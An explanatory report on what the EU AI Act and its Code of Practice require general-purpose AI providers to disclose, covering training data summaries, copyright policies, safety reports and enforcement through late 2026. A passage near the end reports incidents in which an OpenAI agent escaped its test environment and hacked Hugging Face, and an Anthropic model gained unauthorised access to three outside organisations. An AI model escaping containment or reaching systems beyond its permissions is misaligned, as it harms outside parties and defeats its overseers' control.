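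Article 56(2)(d) does concern the right kind of code, and provides that codes should cover the assessment and management of systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof". This helps the coalition only if documenting something includes publishing it, which is not the ordinary meaning. It helps even less with the model documentation, which Article 56 covers in a separate entry about keeping the information up to date. The words "at least" earlier in the paragraph are more useful to the coalition because they suggest that the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 are a minimum for codes, so a code might add to them.

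Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union commits the Union to promoting consumers' right to information. One way the Union can do this is through internal market legislation under Article 114, which is the main legal basis of the AI Act. A court could therefore give some weight to consumers' interests when it interprets the Act. But Article 169 does not give anyone a right to read a company's documents.

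The coalition also argued that publication was proportionate, because the documents would exist anyway and the public faces severe risks it has not consented to. Model documentation would also exist anyway, but it covers small, low-risk models too, and the argument about severe risks is weak for those. The coalition counted the cost of preparing a document for release but not the value of any secrets in it.

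Article 53(1)(d) weighs against these arguments because it expressly requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) contrasts this duty with most of the others, which providers are expected to meet through internal and confidential documents. Since the legislature evidently knew how to require publication, it would be very hard to read a duty to publish the full documentation into points (a) and (b) of the same paragraph, which name particular recipients and leave out the public.

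It is still unclear whether a voluntary code may contain commitments that the Act does not require. Article 53 does not mention contact details, but the final Code has signatories publish them, which helps recipients request the documentation. Signatories must also publish summaries of safety documents where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Because the Code already requires some publication, a more defensible objection is that each commitment must help providers fulfil a duty in the Act. Publishing the documentation could help manage systemic risks, because outsiders may spot dangers. It is harder to show that publication would help authorities or downstream providers receive information that signatories already have to give them.

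BEUC accepted that the Act limited the Code but maintained that the law left the drafters "ample margin" for stronger consumer protection. By contrast, the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, quotes a description of the Code as helping providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones".

Some case law also supports a narrow view. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission, citing judgments that the legislature must lay down essential rules itself (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Their argument concerned systemic risks, but public access to a company's technical documentation is arguably an essential matter too, which would make it a question for the Act. The principle applies less clearly to voluntary commitments.

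The Act therefore gives no basis for requiring providers to publish, but it does not clearly prevent a code from asking them to commit to publication voluntarily. The practical obstacle may have been greater than the legal one, since every commitment beyond the Act gives a company another reason not to sign.

### Ranges, partial publication and release on request

The companies suggested one compromise, which was to give ranges instead of exact figures. Google and the joint paper proposed ranges for parameter counts, and in April Microsoft asked for them for the amount of training data. These proposals concerned confidential recipients, and the idea was partly adopted in the final Form. But ranges would also suit publication, because the public would learn roughly how large a model is without rivals learning the exact number.

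The wider a disclosed range is, the less useful it is. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is precise enough to be useful. But it put the resulting emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a range so wide that readers learn almost nothing from it.

Partial publication needs no change to the Code, which already encourages signatories to consider it. SIIA's submission took a similar view, recommending model cards, the short descriptions that developers commonly publish with their models, as the foundation of transparency under the Code. But companies can stop publishing when they like. Several disclosed their training computation for the first time when the Index's researchers asked for reports in 2024. AI21 Labs gave a figure then, but a year later it no longer disclosed its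 computation, energy use or emissions.

A provider that wanted to publish something could start with the version it prepares for downstream providers, which the March template could generate automatically. This version omits the most sensitive entries, and any company intending to build on the model can obtain it anyway. But it leaves out the training computation and energy figures, so publishing it would do little for people who want to know about a model's environmental impact. They would also need the energy entry, and the companies' papers give little reason to withhold a single total published with the method used to calculate it.

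The coalition's letter of July 2025 proposed release on request as the most minimal form of public access to safety documents. It would protect secrets very little if applied to model documentation, because anyone, including a competitor, could request a document and then pass it on. The coalition acknowledged that the consequences of release on request for a company would be similar to those of publication.

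A stricter version would limit access to vetted researchers who accept a duty of confidentiality. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives such researchers access to some data held by very large online platforms. Similar access to model documentation would let independent experts examine sensitive entries, such as those on the filtering of personal data, while the provider kept its trade secrets. The public would have to rely on what those researchers were free to report.

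## What the public can see under the final Code

The final Code, like every draft, left each signatory to decide whether to publish its model documentation. But the public can see more of some other documents that providers must prepare about their models.

| Document | Who prepares it | Does the provider have to publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | All providers except those of exempt open models | No. The Code encourages signatories to consider it |
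| Training content summary | All providers, including those of open models | Yes |
| Copyright policy | All providers, including those of open models | No. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary |
| Safety framework and model reports | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Only in summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Only the duty to publish the training content summary comes from the Act. The wording on publishing the other documents comes from the Code and applies only to companies that have signed the relevant chapter.

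### The training content summary

Providers must write the summary using the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025), which covers data from every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects it. Under a recital of the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and take due account of trade secrets. The Commission therefore set a different level of detail for each source of data.

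| Source of data | What the summary has to reveal | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available datasets | Name of each large dataset, with a link if there is one | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider has such licences, and for what type of content | Names of the licensors |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
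| Websites the provider scraped | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | All other domains, and individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; a description of any others | How the provider generated it |

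Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer domains, either the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

In the summary, the provider gives only the total amount of data for each type of content, as one of three broad bands, so readers can't tell how much came from each source. The sample model in the Form, with 15 trillion training tokens, would fall in the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion". The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

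In other places the public summary reveals more than the confidential Form. A downstream provider can find the main crawled sites in the summary but not in the Form. The summary must also name the provider's crawlers and any models on the market that generated its synthetic data, which the Code's drafters had dropped from the authorities' list in March. The Commission evidently did not think Microsoft's trade secret objection to naming those models outweighed the public's interest in knowing, at least for models already on the market.

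Rightsholders object that the summary gives them too little information to enforce their rights. A photographer who posts on a large image-sharing site may find that site in the list of domains, but cannot tell whether the provider used their photographs. A small publisher may not find its own domain listed. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular unlisted domain and trained on protected works from it.

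The threshold for naming public datasets also leaves a sizeable gap. A dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the publicly available data of its type that the provider used. Suppose a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, including a collection of two million books with 100,000 tokens each. The books would come to 200 billion tokens, or 2% of the total, so the provider would not have to name the collection, only describe the content of its smaller datasets in general terms.

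The Commission answers that the Act requires a summary, and that a list of individual works would go beyond one. This is a fair reading of the word. The Commission also has a good reason for requiring little disclosure about licensed data, since the rightsholders are parties to the licences and already know about them. That reason does not apply to private datasets bought from brokers and other intermediaries, and this is where rightsholders have their best case. The people whose work is in those datasets may not know about the sale, and the provider has to name a dataset only if its use is already public.

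The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. A rightsholder who needs proof of use has to rely on other remedies, such as a court order for information in an infringement case.

Another criticism is that lists of sources are the wrong thing to ask for. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that mandates like the EU's will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and rationales behind their systems stay hidden. The template leaves most of this out. For example, its section on removing illegal content explicitly excludes how a provider selects data to make a model more capable.

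### The copyright policy

Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires all providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but does not require them to publish it. At one stage of drafting, the Code would have committed signatories to publishing a summary of the policy. The final Copyright chapter only encourages them to publish one, as does the Commission's template.

The public can still see part of what such a policy would cover, because the training content summary has a compulsory field for it. EU law lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. In this field, the provider must describe how it respected these opt-outs before and during data collection, including which technical protocols it followed. A publisher can therefore check whether the provider claims to have respected the kind of opt-out the publisher uses.

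According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Copyright chapter commits signatories to limit infringing output and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints. A songwriter who finds that a model reproduces her lyrics can use the contact point, but she may be unable to read the copyright policy she thinks the company has broken, because the company does not have to publish it in full.

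### Safety frameworks and model reports

Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security chapter covers the publication of safety documents. The coalition's July 2025 letter was about this part of the Code. Under the final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

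This condition determines whether a signatory publishes and how much. For instance, a company might conclude that outside researchers need its cyberattack test results to spot a danger, but don't need its other results. Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice, the signatory will decide first, and the AI Office can disagree.

When a signatory publishes a summary of a model report, it has to include high-level descriptions of its risk assessment results and its safety and security measures. It can remove material where publication would make those measures less effective, for example by showing attackers how a filter works, or would reveal "sensitive commercial information", which seems to be a wider category than trade secrets. Measure 10.2 does not require the signatory to mark what it has removed, so a reader may be unable to tell a short report from a heavily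 cut one.

The Code also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. The signatory must not reasonably foresee the new model causing the risk in a materially different way. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. Finally, the signatory must know of no difference in design or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A company that releases a powerful model in January and a cheaper, slightly weaker version in June would probably have to consider publishing a summary for only the January model. It can leave its framework unpublished only if all its models qualify.

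The earlier model can be one that went on the market before July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This allowance matters less over time for frontier companies, because their new models are much more capable than anything they sold in mid-2025.

The AI Office gets much more information than the public. Signatories must give it the full model report by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact only what national security laws require. They can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they send an interim report and the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith. With the full report, the AI Office can check what the public summary omits and question the omissions.

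### What providers have published

Safety frameworks are fairly easy to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It is doubtful how much the Code contributed to this, since the Anthropic and OpenAI versions predated it and Meta had a framework even though it never signed the Code.

The record on training content summaries is worse, even though developers must publish them. Some have complied, including Hugging Face, which published a summary in the EU format for its small open model SmolLM3. But many developers had provided only sketchy information about their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, of 26 August 2026.

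Some of the summaries may be lawfully missing. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a provider must publish the summary by the time it places a model on the EU market, but it has until 2 August 2027 for models placed there before 2 August 2025. If the provider of an older model cannot recover some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, it can state and justify the gap. Neither exception applies to models released in 2026.

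The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best source for a broader measure of what companies disclose. Its third edition, apparently still the latest, appeared in December 2025. Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computation; 30 cover the model itself, including its properties, its risks and how the company tested it; and 36 cover how people use the model and the effects of that use.

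The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. They compiled reports on six others from public information, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could respond to their scores before publication. The scores reflect effort as well as openness, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

The three highest scorers, IBM among them, averaged 78 points. Seven companies in the middle, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Training data and training computation were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and both are in the Model Documentation Form.

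Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about the model itself. This group of four indicators includes the model's size and architecture, which the Form also covers. A company can miss a point despite disclosing some of the facts an indicator covers, because the indicator may require all of them. Still, Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Transparency chapter, which commits them to recording the size and architecture of their models for the AI Office.

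Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), but this is weak evidence that the Code made them more open. Wan and colleagues trace most of the difference to matters such as usage policies, and signatories range from IBM at the top to Mistral near the bottom. The models assessed, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, also all came out before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the scores are more useful as a baseline for later editions than as a test of the Code.

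Bommasani has worked on the Index since its first edition in 2023 and is the corresponding author of the 2025 paper. The team prepared that paper in the same year that he finished drafting the Code's Transparency chapter. The Index does not score compliance with the Code, so he was not assessing his own work, but readers may want to keep his involvement in both in mind when the paper compares signatories with other companies.

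### The position in late 2026

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which make several of the most widely used open models, are not on the list, so the Code's encouragement to consider publishing model documentation does not apply to them.

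Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These fines can also apply to a provider that fails to publish its training content summary.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He takes them as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have their documentation ready. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor the use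 of their models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies it contacted included developers that had not published the training content summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

Virkkunen did not name the companies in August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents about these incidents, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

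These requests concern safety and copyright. No request for a completed Model Documentation Form is publicly known, nor is any fine or formal finding that a provider broke its documentation duties. The AI Office may have requested forms without the public knowing, since it has no duty to announce its requests and Article 78 protects the confidentiality of the answers.

The new powers will therefore inform the AI Office more than the public, except in the case of the training content summary. The public won't see model documentation that the AI Office makes a provider hand over, but anyone can read a missing summary once the AI Office makes the provider publish it. Outsiders can also see when a summary is missing and report it through the AI Office's complaint tool. Downstream providers have a separate channel, which they could use if a model provider withholds information it owes them.

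The July 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, mainly affected other parts of the Act and do not seem to have changed who can see what. The rules for high-risk AI systems will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay affects disclosure indirectly, because companies that build such systems on someone else's model will have to explain them to their customers later than planned. The confidentiality rules stayed the same, and the Commission was asking about missing training content summaries a month after the amendments.

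The Code has not visibly changed either. In September 2026 the Commission's page still offered the text of 10 July 2025, with no mention of a revision. Copyright is the most likely area for new rules. Until 3 November, the Commission consulted on several subjects, including the use of protected content in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Rightsholders could use the consultation to ask for a more detailed summary, but the Commission would not have to propose one.
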